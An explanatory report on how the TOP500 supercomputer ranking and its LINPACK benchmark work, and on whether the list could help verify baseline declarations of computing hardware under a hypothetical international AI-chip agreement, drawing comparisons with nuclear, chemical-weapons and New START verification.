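# The TOP500 List as a Registry of Large Computing Systems

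## What the TOP500 is and how it ranks computers

The TOP500 is a public ranking of the 500 fastest computers for which someone has voluntarily submitted a result on a single test, the LINPACK benchmark. A new edition has come out every June and November since 1993. Each entry lists the machine's name, owner, country, maker and year of installation, with a one-line description of the hardware and several performance figures. Public laboratories and computing centres run seven of the current top ten machines, the Italian energy company Eni has two, and Microsoft has one.

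The list's compilers, according to TOP500, are Erich Strohmaier and Horst Simon of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Jack Dongarra of the University of Tennessee, and Martin Meuer of the firm Prometeus. Hans Meuer of the University of Mannheim, who started the project with Strohmaier, also compiled it until his death in 2014.

### Origin and purpose

In the mid-1980s Hans Meuer began running a small annual conference in Mannheim, which he opened with statistics on how many supercomputers there were, where they were and who had made them. Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015) explain in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing* that these counts stopped being useful as supercomputers became more varied. At first "supercomputer" meant a vector machine (one that applies a single instruction to a whole row of numbers) from a few firms such as Cray, Fujitsu and NEC. By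 the end of the decade the market also included small vector machines and massively parallel ones, in which a great many processors share the work, but the count gave a modest machine the same weight as an enormous one. After two years of trying alternatives, Meuer and Strohmaier settled on a fixed-length list ranked by measured speed. They chose 500 because earlier studies suggested that they could find at least that many qualifying machines.

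Strohmaier compiled the first list in June 1993 for the Mannheim conference and, according to TOP500's *Erich Strohmaier*, expected to do it only once. He and Meuer then wondered how much would change in five months, and they compiled the list again for the Supercomputing conference in Portland, Oregon, that November. The project has continued since.

The TOP500 was created for commercial and technical purposes, not for arms control or regulation. TOP500's *Introduction and Objectives* lists its intended readers as manufacturers, users and potential users, who wanted to know how many systems there were, where they were and what they were used for, and to understand the market better. The editors soon found the trends more valuable than any single edition. Strohmaier and colleagues note that about 190 of the 500 systems used to change from one edition to the next, so readers could see new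 technologies arrive by comparing lists.

That history has affected the data. Under the rule in TOP500's description of the table, machines at a vendor's own sites may make up at most 5% of that vendor's total performance on the list. This is sensible for market statistics, since a computer at its maker's own site is not a sale, but it would leave a gap in a register of what exists. The editors also reserve the right to exclude any system that cannot handle a range of scientific problems, or whose main purpose is a high ranking. They write in TOP500's *About* that they use a single benchmark partly because it is the easiest way to get manufacturers, countries and sites to compete. Competition attracts owners who want the prestige, but it gives owners who would rather stay quiet no reason to take part.

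### The LINPACK benchmark

Any machine that can solve a set of linear equations fast enough is eligible for the TOP500, whatever its design. The editors have never defined "supercomputer" and use this benchmark instead.

LINPACK was originally a software package for solving such equations. Its 1979 users' guide had an appendix with timings on 23 computers, so that readers could estimate how long their own problems would take. The benchmark grew out of that appendix and is "in some sense, an accident", according to the project's own FAQ, reprinted in R&D World's *TOP500 Answers the Most Frequently Asked Questions about the Project* (2015). The TOP500 chose it in 1993 mainly because so many people had already run it. The main alternative, the NAS Parallel Benchmarks, was closer to real applications, but results were available for no more than 40% of the systems.

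The version in use today is HPL, short for High-Performance LINPACK. The task is to solve A x = b, which stands for n equations in n unknowns. The matrix A holds the coefficients, and it is dense, meaning that practically none of them are zero and there are no gaps to exploit. A run goes like this:

1. Choose n, and fill the matrix with random numbers. Operators usually pick an n large enough to fill the machine's memory, because HPL reaches its best speed there.
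2. Split A into two triangular matrices, L and U (this is LU factorization). It is the elimination method from school algebra: subtract multiples of the first equation from all the others until the first unknown has gone from them, then do the same with the second unknown, and so on. Before each round the program moves the row with the largest leading coefficient to the top, which keeps rounding errors from growing. This is partial pivoting.
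3. Solve the two triangular systems by working out one unknown at a time. Compared with the factorization this takes hardly any work.
4. Check the answer by putting x back into the equations. The leftover, A x − b, has to be no bigger than the rounding errors of 64-bit arithmetic would explain for a problem of that size.
5. Divide the number of arithmetic operations by the time taken.

The number of operations in the last step is calculated from n rather than counted. Clearing the first unknown from the other equations takes one multiplication and one subtraction for each remaining coefficient, or about 2n² operations. The second takes about 2(n − 1)², the third about 2(n − 2)², and the total is roughly ⅔n³. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* rules out fast matrix multiplication such as Strassen's algorithm, which gets the same answer with fewer operations. Since the count depends only on n,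 a machine using such a method would be credited with operations it had not performed.

The result is a rate in floating-point operations per second (flop/s). An operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. A petaflop/s is 10^15 flop/s, and an exaflop/s is 10^18 flop/s.

For example, Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) give n as 37,647,359 for LineShine, the Chinese machine now in first place, in the June 2026 data file. Its matrix had about 1.4 quadrillion coefficients, which would fill about 11.3 petabytes of memory at eight bytes each. Two thirds of n³ is about 3.56 × 10^22 operations, which would take around 16,200 seconds, or four and a half hours, at LineShine's reported 2.198 exaflop/s.

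An entry is evidence that a machine of a certain size existed and ran for a few hours without failing. Strohmaier and colleagues write that the editors insisted on measured results to keep out "outlandish" estimates for systems that "did not reliably function or even exist", and that they have since seen many new machines too unstable to finish the test.

The score is a much weaker guide to what a machine is good for. LINPACK performance depends heavily on arithmetic speed and hardly at all on memory speed, so most real programs run much slower than the score suggests. The editors complain in TOP500's *About* that politicians tend to treat a machine's rank as valid for every application, "which of course is not true".

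### Rmax, Rpeak and precision

Each entry has two speeds. Rmax, which decides the ranking, is the best rate the machine reached on LINPACK. Rpeak is the highest rate the hardware could reach in theory, calculated by multiplying the number of processor cores by the clock cycles per second and the operations a core can complete in each cycle. LineShine has 13,789,440 cores running at 1.55 billion cycles per second, so its Rpeak of 2.736 exaflop/s corresponds to 128 operations per core per cycle. LINPACK typically comes closer to Rpeak than any realistic application does.

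Both figures refer to double precision, or FP64, which is arithmetic on numbers stored in 64 bits, enough for about sixteen significant digits. Much scientific simulation needs this precision because small rounding errors can accumulate over billions of steps. Low precision means numbers of 16, 8 or 4 bits. A 16-bit number has only two to four significant digits, but a chip can process many more of them per second, and most AI training and use is accurate enough with them. The TOP500's rules do not allow low precision, even if the program later corrects the answer to full accuracy. A companion benchmark, HPL-MxP, covers that method.

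An accelerator is a processor that works alongside a computer's general-purpose processors, or in the same package with them, and does large amounts of similar arithmetic in parallel. AI accelerators, or AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100, do low-precision matrix arithmetic especially fast. Many also handle FP64, so the same product can be used in a physics laboratory or a commercial AI cluster. Microsoft's Eagle, at No. 7, uses H100s. The Next Platform (2025) counted 21 new machines on the November 2025 list that paired Intel processors with Nvidia's H100, H200 or B200 chips. Those 21 supplied 47.3% of the FP64 performance that the new machines added.

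### The November 2026 list

The 68th edition came out on 16 November 2026 at the SC26 conference in Chicago. TOP500 (2026) reports that the top ten has not changed since June, so the table uses the more detailed June figures from TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The last column is calculated by division.

| Rank | System | Site | Rmax (exaflop/s) | Rpeak (exaflop/s) | Rmax as share of Rpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
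| 1 | LineShine | National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China | 2.198 | 2.736 | 80% |
| 2 | El Capitan | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US | 1.809 | 2.821 | 64% |
| 3 | Frontier | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US | 1.353 | 2.056 | 66% |
| 4 | Aurora | Argonne National Laboratory, US | 1.012 | 1.980 | 51% |
| 5 | JUPITER Booster | Jülich Supercomputing Centre, Germany | 1.000 | 1.226 | 82% |

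El Capitan has the higher theoretical peak, so a ranking by Rpeak would put it ahead of LineShine. LineShine has no accelerators (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026), while the other four machines in the table all use them.

*Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026), from the Russian trade site ServerNews, reports that a machine needed 2.857 petaflop/s to rank 500th in November, up from 2.662 in June. All 500 systems together reached 19.57 exaflop/s, up 4.4%, and the five machines in the table account for nearly 38% of that. Accelerators were present in 291 systems. Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026) counts 163 systems in the United States and 18 in China.

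Only 27 systems were new, the fewest in the list's history, compared with about 190 that were once replaced every six months. ServerNews sees this as a sign that the market has matured. The Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение, in *Ефект плато в ексафлопсну еру* (2026), gives more weight to investment moving to specialised AI facilities. The ranking alone can't settle the question, because it doesn't distinguish between systems that were never built and systems that were built but never submitted.

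That ambiguity is a nuisance for market statistics, but it would matter much more under an international agreement on AI hardware. Suppose a group of states agreed to cap the AI chips each may hold, and to put scientific machines under separate rules so that research could continue. They would first need to know which machines were scientific. The TOP500 is an obvious place to look because it is free and public, goes back 33 years, and usually names the processors. Could the parties use it to find out which scientific machines exist?

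## What a baseline declaration has to do

A baseline declaration is a party's full statement of what it holds when an agreement begins. The party's later reports list changes to the baseline, and inspectors compare what they see with it, so a mistake in it is hard to notice afterwards. Suppose a country has 100,000 AI chips and declares 80,000. If the other 20,000 stay hidden, every later count at the declared sites will match what the country reported.

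No international agreement on AI chips has produced a baseline declaration. But states have drawn up baselines for nuclear material, chemical weapons and long-range missiles, and several groups have published proposals for AI. These give a reasonable idea of what the TOP500 would have to do to serve as a baseline.

### How three existing regimes begin

| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START (2011–2026) |
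|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | States without nuclear weapons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty | Every state party | The United States and Russia |
| What they declare | Nuclear material, from the point where it is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel | Chemical weapons, production plants since 1946, development sites | Long-range missiles, their launchers and warheads, heavy bombers |
| Unit | Grams or kilograms of each element | Weight of each chemical, number of munitions | Individual missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads |
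| First deadline | 30 days after the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect | 30 days after the convention takes effect for that state | 45 days after the treaty took effect |
| Checks | Visits, independent measurements, examination of records | Visits to declared sites, challenge inspections elsewhere | Up to 18 short-notice inspections a year, satellites |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs the nuclear system to detect any diversion of civilian material to weapons. Its agreements are modeled on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually cited as INFCIRC/153. A state whose agreement takes effect on 10 March must report by 30 April the nuclear material it held on 31 March. Using one date for all the material prevents a shipment between two sites from being counted twice or missed. The IAEA builds a single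 inventory from the report. The state then reports each month's changes within 30 days of the end of the month, and twice a year the IAEA sends back its own running total for comparison.

States report plutonium in grams. For enriched uranium, they report both the total weight and the weight of the isotopes that can sustain a chain reaction. These weights are hard to compare, so the IAEA also converts them into "effective kilograms" when it sets thresholds and plans inspections. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. Uranium enriched to 1% or more counts as its weight multiplied by the square of its enrichment, so a kilogram at 90% counts as 0.81 and a tonne at 4% counts as 1.6. Ten tonnes of natural uranium count as one effective kilogram.

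AI proposals use a similar conversion, the H100-equivalent, which expresses any collection of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same low-precision computing capacity. The nuclear practice of reporting raw weights first is worth copying. If the parties list chips by model and number instead of reporting only the converted total, they can redo the conversion when they change their minds about how to weight a chip.

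INFCIRC/153 also sets a precedent for putting some holdings under lighter rules, which the parties to an AI agreement might want to do for scientific computers. A state can ask the IAEA to exempt small amounts of material, such as up to a kilogram of plutonium. It can also take material out of safeguards for a military use that the treaty allows, but it must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition. An exemption is recorded as a decrease in inventory, and the agreement must provide for safeguards to resume if the state stores or processes the exempt material together with safeguarded material. States could treat a physics laboratory's chips the same way, by declaring them, marking them as exempt, and cancelling the exemption if the chips moved to a commercial cluster. Leaving the chips out of the declaration would be much riskier, because there would be no declared number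 to check.

IAEA inspectors can visit to verify the initial report, usually with a week's notice. They examine records, take their own measurements and, where the state has agreed to it, attach seals. At this stage they can go anywhere that the report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material, so a state that omits a site from its report normally keeps inspectors away from it. To go elsewhere, the IAEA has to arrange a "special inspection" with the state, although its board can demand urgent action if the state objects.

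Declarations under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) administers, are wider. *Article III* requires each party to declare first whether it has any chemical weapons, so "none" is a formal statement that other parties can hold a government to. The IAEA moved in the same direction in September 2005. According to the agency, its board decided that states with only small quantities of nuclear material must send initial reports too.

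A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention that has chemical weapons must declare their precise location, the total quantity and a detailed inventory. The inventory should add up to the total, which inspectors can check before they travel. The duty covers weapons a state owns and weapons on territory it controls, so a weapon that one state keeps in another should appear in two declarations. An AI agreement would need the same overlap for cloud computing, where an American company may own a cluster in Malaysia or the Gulf. If both governments have to report the cluster, both would have to omit it to keep it hidden.

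In their chemical declarations, states must also report any production plants they have had since 1 January 1946, including closed ones, and any weapons or production equipment they have transferred or received since then. They may leave out weapons that they buried before 1977 and have not dug up, or dumped at sea before 1985. This exception is large, but it is stated in the text, so everyone can allow for it. The history helps inspectors judge whether a declared stockpile is plausible. The equivalent for AI would be a record of chips bought and sold, as well as chips now installed.

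New START capped the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, each side could have up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers, including those not deployed. The two governments exchanged a database of numbers, types and locations, and each missile and bomber carried a unique identifier. When something changed, they sent a notification. The notification form, which the U.S. Department of Defense publishes, has spaces for the place, the items' identifiers, the new total and the date.

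New START's negotiators chose units that both sides could check. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles, each of which holds one warhead. The host country could cover the vehicles to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them. Neither side normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count there. The negotiators agreed to count each bomber as one warhead, although it might carry 16 to 20. This badly understated the bombers' firepower, but both sides could check the count. People who design an AI declaration will face the same choice between a unit that is easy to check and one that measures capability accurately. Inspectors can count chips in a rack fairly easily, but the computing power those chips deliver in practice depends on networking and software that the owner may not want to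 show.

The database stayed current only while both governments cooperated. Russia announced in February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, and according to the U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025), it did not provide the update due for 1 March. The United States withheld its own update in response, and in June it stopped sending notifications as well. From then until New START expired on 5 February 2026, each side had an ageing baseline and its own satellite observations.

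### How inspectors found a false baseline

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the government sent its initial report in early May. It declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel rods in a single run in 1990.

IAEA inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. Newly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one of its isotopes slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium in a sample gives a rough date for the separation. The samples suggested that the plant had separated plutonium several times, in different years. The declared plutonium also did not match the waste said to have come from the same fuel. North Korea had probably made more plutonium than it had reported, though inspectors could not tell from the samples how much more. American satellite photographs then showed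 two sites that looked like hidden waste stores. The IAEA asked for a special inspection of them in February 1993. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The inspectors caught the error partly because the declaration was so specific. A laboratory could disprove a claim of "one run in 1990" more easily than a vaguer one. Inspectors could also check a chip declaration if it gave the model, number, supplier and delivery date of the chips in each cluster, because they could compare it with the supplier's own records.

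But the samples could only show that something was missing. To find out where it might be, the IAEA needed photographs from outside the safeguards system. In an earlier and more serious case, Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while it had a full safeguards agreement in force. According to the IAEA, these two cases showed that it also had to look for material and activities that states had not declared. Some of the new measures required legal powers that the IAEA did not have, so in 1997 its board approved a model for an additional agreement.

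### What the AI proposals ask for

In *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory compare the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. They divide enforcement into three problems: preventing monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that aren't monitored. They expect most existing chips to come under monitoring through declarations that countries make when they join an agreement. Seven of the eight proposals include a registry of chip locations.

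Finding undeclared chips is the problem they consider most likely to defeat an agreement. They estimate that satellites can't reliably detect clusters below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, so a regime meant to control smaller ones depends heavily on honest declarations.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that believes AI much more capable than humans could cause human extinction, drafted one of the eight proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that prohibits AI training runs of more than 10^24 total operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. That is about $500,000 worth of chips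 at 2025 prices, or two standard eight-chip servers.

The limit is strict because small clusters can be combined. An H100 can do about 10^15 low-precision operations per second. If training uses half of that capacity, 16 H100s reach 10^22 operations in about two weeks and 10^24 in about four years. One unmonitored cluster of that size would take too long to complete a prohibited run, but a few hundred working together could do it in days.

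Scher and colleagues would locate existing chips by combining mandatory reporting with supply-chain records, power monitoring, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. They don't rely on declarations alone, which seems right given the North Korean case.

Other proposals would set the threshold much higher, though only four of the eight set one. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, *A Narrow Path* would require a licence for clusters from 10^17 flop/s and *Keep the Future Human* from 10^18, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. The threshold could also be based on electrical power. By their conversion, 1 megawatt supplies about 1,000 H100-equivalents, so a 1-megawatt threshold would be about sixty times looser than the limit of 16 H100s, but it would cover any large computer regardless of its chips.

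*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how the first count might work. Countries would report their chips, and inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they are not moved. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, partly because few companies make advanced chips, and partly because a single training run can increasingly be spread over many data centres (distributed training).

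Distributed training also makes it harder to choose a threshold. If only sites with more than 5,000 chips have to report, a government can build several sites just under that number and connect them. Scher and Thiergart conclude that monitoring even fairly small data centres may be necessary. An alternative is to add up each owner's chips across all its sites. The nuclear rules already do something like this for exports. Small shipments to the same country within three months require notification if together they exceed one effective kilogram.

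Their later steps also depend on the first count. For example, they suggest that a data centre log what its chips have done and use the log to show that it doesn't have enough unexplained chip-hours left for a forbidden training run. This argument works only if the number of chips is right. If a data centre declares 10,000 chips but has 12,000, it has nearly 1.5 million undeclared chip-hours every month.

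Koopmanschap and Barten tabulate the measures in the eight proposals. None of these measures uses the TOP500 or any other existing ranking as a declaration, and none exempts scientific machines. Scher and Thiergart would exclude facilities based on the type of chip they use and perhaps the number they have. The institute's draft agreement bases its limit on unmonitored chips on cluster size, so a university with 500 H100s would need monitoring just as a company would. Anyone who wanted separate treatment for science would have to add their own rules to these schemes.

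They would also have to decide what to do about computers without AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten leave general-purpose processors out of their analysis. If declarations did the same, China could omit LineShine, which has no accelerators.

### Seven tests

The precedents and proposals suggest seven tests for any list that is supposed to serve as a baseline.

1. Duty to report. Every party has to declare what it holds above the threshold, or declare that it holds nothing. Without this duty, a missing entry proves nothing.
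2. Fixed threshold. The parties agree in advance how much hardware makes a cluster reportable, and the amount stays the same until they change it. The speed needed for 500th place on the TOP500 rises as faster machines join, so a machine can drop off that list without losing a single chip.
3. Right unit. The declaration counts something that matters for the limit and that an inspector can also count. For AI hardware this means chips by model and number, with H100-equivalents calculated from them.
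4. Completeness. Everything above the threshold is there, including machines that a foreign company owns. Nobody can judge this from the declaration alone, so the checker needs a separate estimate of the total.
5. Accuracy. Each entry gives the correct chips, owner and location, and all entries describe the situation on the same day.
6. Updating. Parties report additions, transfers and removals by a deadline. Removals are easy to neglect, but if nobody reports them, the same chips may appear at both their old site and their new one.
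7. Access for checking. Inspectors can enter the declared sites and count, and they have some way to follow up on a site that the declaration leaves out.

A treaty could repair failures on some of these tests more easily than on others. Governments could make reporting to a voluntary list compulsory, set deadlines for changes and open the sites to inspectors. They would find it harder to fix the unit or the gaps in coverage, because these depend on what the organisers measured and who chose to take part, so a list that fails on either needs data from other sources.

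### The case for a lighter standard

A list can fail several of these tests and still be useful for checking a declaration that someone else has written. If the TOP500 shows a machine with 10,000 accelerators at a certain institute and the government's declaration has nothing there, inspectors can ask the government about that machine, even if the list is incomplete. The explanation may be innocent, since the institute may have dismantled the machine, sold the chips or renamed the system. Koopmanschap and Barten count public documents among the ways to find undeclared facilities. However, a machine that appears in the declaration but not on the TOP500 is no cause for suspicion.

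Even a public list with modest coverage could help expose careless cheating. Suppose the list includes 30% of a country's reportable machines, and the government leaves ten machines out of its declaration at random. The chance that all ten are also missing from the list is 0.7^10, or about 3%, so comparing the declaration with the list would expose at least one of them about 97% of the time.

A government that cheated competently would check the list first and hide machines that aren't on it, so comparing its declaration with the list would find nothing. The list still limits what a government can hide, because no government can safely omit a computer that the TOP500 has already described publicly. It would have to hide chips that were never public or buy new ones in secret, which is harder than leaving a known machine out of the declaration.

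The parties would need to provide for this use in the agreement. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors' ordinary access to verify the baseline depends on the state's own report and the inspections that follow from it, so a public listing would not by itself give them access. The IAEA also has to keep confidential what states tell it. If an AI agreement had the same rule, outsiders could read the TOP500 but not the declarations, so the inspecting agency would have to compare the two itself.

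Checking a baseline declaration against the TOP500 should start with editions from before serious negotiations began, when owners submitted results with no treaty limit in mind. Once an agreement looks likely, an owner who wants to hide a new machine can just not submit it. A list from two or three years before the signing could therefore be more useful for catching omissions than the latest one, as long as most of the machines on it are still running.

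## How a machine gets onto the list and what is checked

Submission to the TOP500 is voluntary, and some operators run LINPACK without sending in the result. Sites often run it on new computers because several hours under full load will expose faulty parts. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) names China's national laboratories and the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois among the sites that boycott the list even if they run the test. A machine missing from the list may therefore still have a LINPACK result. If an agreement made reporting compulsory, it could start with the results owners already have.

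### Submitting a result

The submitter opens an account on the TOP500 website and fills in a form. TOP500's 2026 call for participation does not restrict who may submit. The submitter need not be the machine's owner, since the compilers mention asking "the supplier of the information" to put them in touch with the site. They ask for eight pieces of information, not all of which appear in the published data file.

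| What the submitter provides | What the June 2026 data file contains |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Company name |
| Computer system | One line with the model, processor, accelerator and network |
| Installation site, with the institution's full name | Name, sometimes with a web address |
| Location | Town and country, with no town for some machines |
| Year of installation or last major update | One year |
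| Field of application (type of customer and typical use) | One broad category |
| Number of processors, and their type if necessary | Number of cores |
| Memory configuration | Nothing |

The right-hand column describes the file by Meuer and colleagues, which leaves out some information an inspector would want. The file gives the town of Microsoft's Eagle as "None" and leaves the field blank for both of Eni's machines. It lists Amsterdam for ISEG2, which belongs to the cloud company Nebius, but this could be an office address because Nebius has its head office there.

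The categories are also too broad to show which machines are scientific. El Capitan is listed under "Research", although it belongs to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons. ISEG2 is listed under "Others".

For the November 2026 edition, new machines had to be submitted by 24 October and installed by 1 November, which was also the deadline for improved LINPACK results. The June dates were the 5th and the 12th. (An older page, TOP500's *Submit Results*, gives 16 and 23 May, so the call for the relevant year is worth checking.) These deadlines apply only to new machines and new results. A machine already on the list can stay there with a measurement from years earlier, and its owner doesn't have to confirm that it is still running. The list therefore differs from a baseline declaration, which would need every entry to describe the same day.

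Submitters agree that their information is correct "to the best of your knowledge", so someone who unknowingly passes on a colleague's wrong figure has not broken the agreement. Prometeus, the German firm that operates the list, decides whether to include a machine and where to rank it. It can remove an entry without notice or a reason, and submitters accept that no court will review the decision. These terms are ordinary for a private ranking, but a treaty body would have to record each removal and the reason for it.

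According to the FAQ that R&D World reprinted, the submitter sends the LINPACK output to Jack Dongarra, with details of the computer, the compiler, the optimization and the site. SCC23's *HPL rules and validation*, written for a student computing competition, includes sample output for a matrix of size 102,144. The run took 514.92 seconds at 1,380 billion operations per second, and the accuracy test was marked "PASSED". Two thirds of 102,144³ is about 7.10 × 10^14, and dividing by the time gives the stated speed. Anyone who receives the output can repeat this calculation, but the output is plain text, so a person who changed one number could easily change the others to match. The FAQ also allows submitters to replace the factorization and solver with their own code, in which case the list's compilers are relying on software they may never have seen.

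### The rules for the benchmark run

The amount of work counted in a LINPACK score comes from a formula, so the technical rules have to ensure that the machine actually does that much work.

The first requirement is LU factorization with partial pivoting. Without a prescribed method, two machines could do different amounts of work to solve the same equations, and their scores would not be comparable. Operators would also be tempted to skip pivoting, because moving rows takes time on a large computer, where thousands of processors share the matrix.

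The ban on Strassen's method prevents a different shortcut. Nearly all the work in a large LU factorization is matrix multiplication. If you cut two matrices into quarters, multiplying them the ordinary way takes eight multiplications of quarter-sized blocks. Volker Strassen found in 1969 that seven are enough, with some extra additions. The same method works on each of the smaller blocks, so after five rounds only (7/8)^5, or 51%, of the original multiplications remain. A machine that did this would finish in little more than half the time and get nearly double the correct score.

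The list's compilers also require 64-bit arithmetic throughout, which rules out the low-precision method that HPL-MxP measures. That method is much faster because each round of correcting the rough answer takes only about n² operations. CHIE-4, owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, ranked 21st in June 2026. It reached 3.3 exaflop/s on HPL-MxP, which TOP500 puts at 24.4 times its LINPACK speed, and would have ranked above LineShine if SoftBank had been able to submit that figure.

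Emulation gets double-precision results from hardware that works in shorter numbers. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) describes one method, the Ozaki scheme, which Ozaki and colleagues proposed in 2012. The program splits each 64-bit number into several short pieces, multiplies the pieces on fast low-precision units, and adds up the products. By estimates in *Ozaki 2.5* (2026), emulation on Nvidia's Rubin chip would be about six to eight times as fast as the chip's own FP64 arithmetic. The call for participation excludes methods that emulate floating-point arithmetic "in software using integer arithmetic". Read literally, this doesn't cover emulation on low-precision floating-point units, which Mukunoki also discusses. But according to *Ozaki 2.5*, the TOP500 does not currently accept emulation by the Ozaki scheme at all. The rule matters most for AI chips, whose low-precision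 units are by far their fastest part.

The accuracy test at the end of a run can't enforce these bans. After enough rounds of correction, an answer can be as accurate as one computed in 64 bits throughout, and *Ozaki 2.5* notes that GPUs using exact emulation routinely pass. Comparing the score with Rpeak is more useful, because a machine can't run faster than its theoretical maximum. If someone submitted an emulated result six times the hardware's FP64 peak, the list's compilers would notice at once. A smaller cheat would be harder to spot, since one round of Strassen's method could raise a score by up to 14% and the result might look like a well-tuned machine.

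A 14% error could move a machine several places in the ranking. It is much less serious in a baseline, where the number of chips matters more than the speed and leaving out a machine is worse than listing one with an inflated figure.

### What the compilers verify

The compilers cross-check different sources of information. For a random sample of the 500 systems, they also ask whoever supplied the entry to put them in direct contact with the site, which then confirms the details. They say this gives them "basic information about the quality of the list in total", but most entries in any given edition will not be in the sample.

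The call doesn't give the size of the sample. If the compilers contacted 50 sites and five of the 500 entries were false, they would have about a 41% chance of including at least one false entry. They would still have to recognise it as false, and the supplier would be the one putting them in touch with the site. This procedure should catch a salesman who got the number of processors wrong, but it would do little against a manufacturer and a site that had agreed on a false story, or against a government that controlled both.

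The compilers reserve the right to verify LINPACK results independently, but their call for submissions does not mention site visits or hardware counts. IAEA inspectors, by contrast, take their own measurements.

A stronger remote check is possible in principle, because verifying a solution takes far less work than finding it, and under the rules in the 2015 FAQ everyone uses the same matrix generator. LineShine's solution consists of 37.6 million numbers, which would fit in a 300-megabyte file. Anyone with that file could regenerate the matrix and put the numbers back into the equations with about 3 × 10^15 operations, less than a ten-millionth of the original work. An inspecting agency could also pick the matrix's random numbers itself and set a deadline, so that a government could not prepare the answer beforehand. A correct answer by the deadline would show that the government had access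 to a very powerful computer. The agency still wouldn't know where the computer was or who owned it, and the operator might have used low precision to finish sooner.

The compilers exclude special-purpose systems and any machine assembled just to run LINPACK, however accurate their results are. They expect a listed machine to be "persistent and available for use for an extended period of time". Otherwise a manufacturer could briefly connect its unsold stock, take a high place on the list and then ship the parts. Excluding such machines improves the ranking, but a baseline would have to count their chips.

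The limit on machines at vendors' own sites applies to each vendor separately. HPE made both El Capitan and Frontier, which total 3.162 exaflop/s, so those two alone would let it list 5% of that, or 158 petaflop/s, at its own sites. One machine at an HPE site is Portage, which was No. 85 in June with 24.5 petaflop/s. The slowest machine on the November list ran at 2.857 petaflop/s, so a vendor with a total below about 57 petaflop/s could not list any machine at its own sites if the compilers applied the limit strictly.

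The compilers evidently don't always leave out machines at vendors' sites. Meuer and colleagues list Microsoft Azure as both the manufacturer and the site of Eagle, and Nebius as both for ISEG2. The compilers may treat cloud companies as customers, or they may be applying the provision that rounding favours the vendor. Whatever the reason, an outsider can't tell from the rule which machines at vendors' sites will be missing.

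### Checking LineShine's entry from outside

An outsider can check whether the figures in an entry agree with one another. LineShine is a good example because it tops the list and many people have published descriptions of it.

1. Time. The matrix size and the speed together imply a run of about four and a half hours, as calculated earlier, which is believable for such a large machine. The entry also gives a power draw of 42.22 megawatts, so the run would have used about 190 megawatt-hours. An inspector could ask the electricity supplier for records of a load that large.
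2. Memory. The matrix fills 11.3 petabytes. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, gives the total memory as roughly 13 petabytes, so the matrix would take up about 87%. Netlib's *HPL Frequently Asked Questions* has 80% as a rule of thumb.
3. Processors. Each LX2 processor has 304 cores. Dividing 13,789,440 by 304 gives exactly 45,360 processors. Each node (a self-contained computer within the machine) has two of them, which makes 22,680 nodes, and Dongarra has the same number.
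4. Peak speed. The stated Rpeak works out at 128 operations per core per cycle, which fits the design of the processor. A matrix unit that handles an 8 × 8 block of numbers in each cycle would do 64 multiplications and 64 additions, which accounts for the 128.

The entry passes all four checks, but several published descriptions of LineShine don't. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* combines the official number of cores with 20,480 nodes, which would hold only 12,451,840 cores. TechNode (2026) also gives 20,480 nodes, but "more than 2.45 million" cores, apparently 12.45 million with the first digit missing. Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) gives 92 cabinets and around 47,000 processors. In the table, an asterisk marks a number calculated from the others.

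| Source | Nodes | Processors | Cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP500 entry | 22,680* | 45,360* | 13,789,440 |
| Dongarra | 22,680 | 45,360* | 13,698,720 |
| Tom's Hardware | 20,480 | 40,960* | 13,789,440 |
| TechNode | 20,480 | 40,960 | more than 2.45 million |
| Institute of Physics Belgrade | 23,552* | around 47,000 | nearly 14 million |

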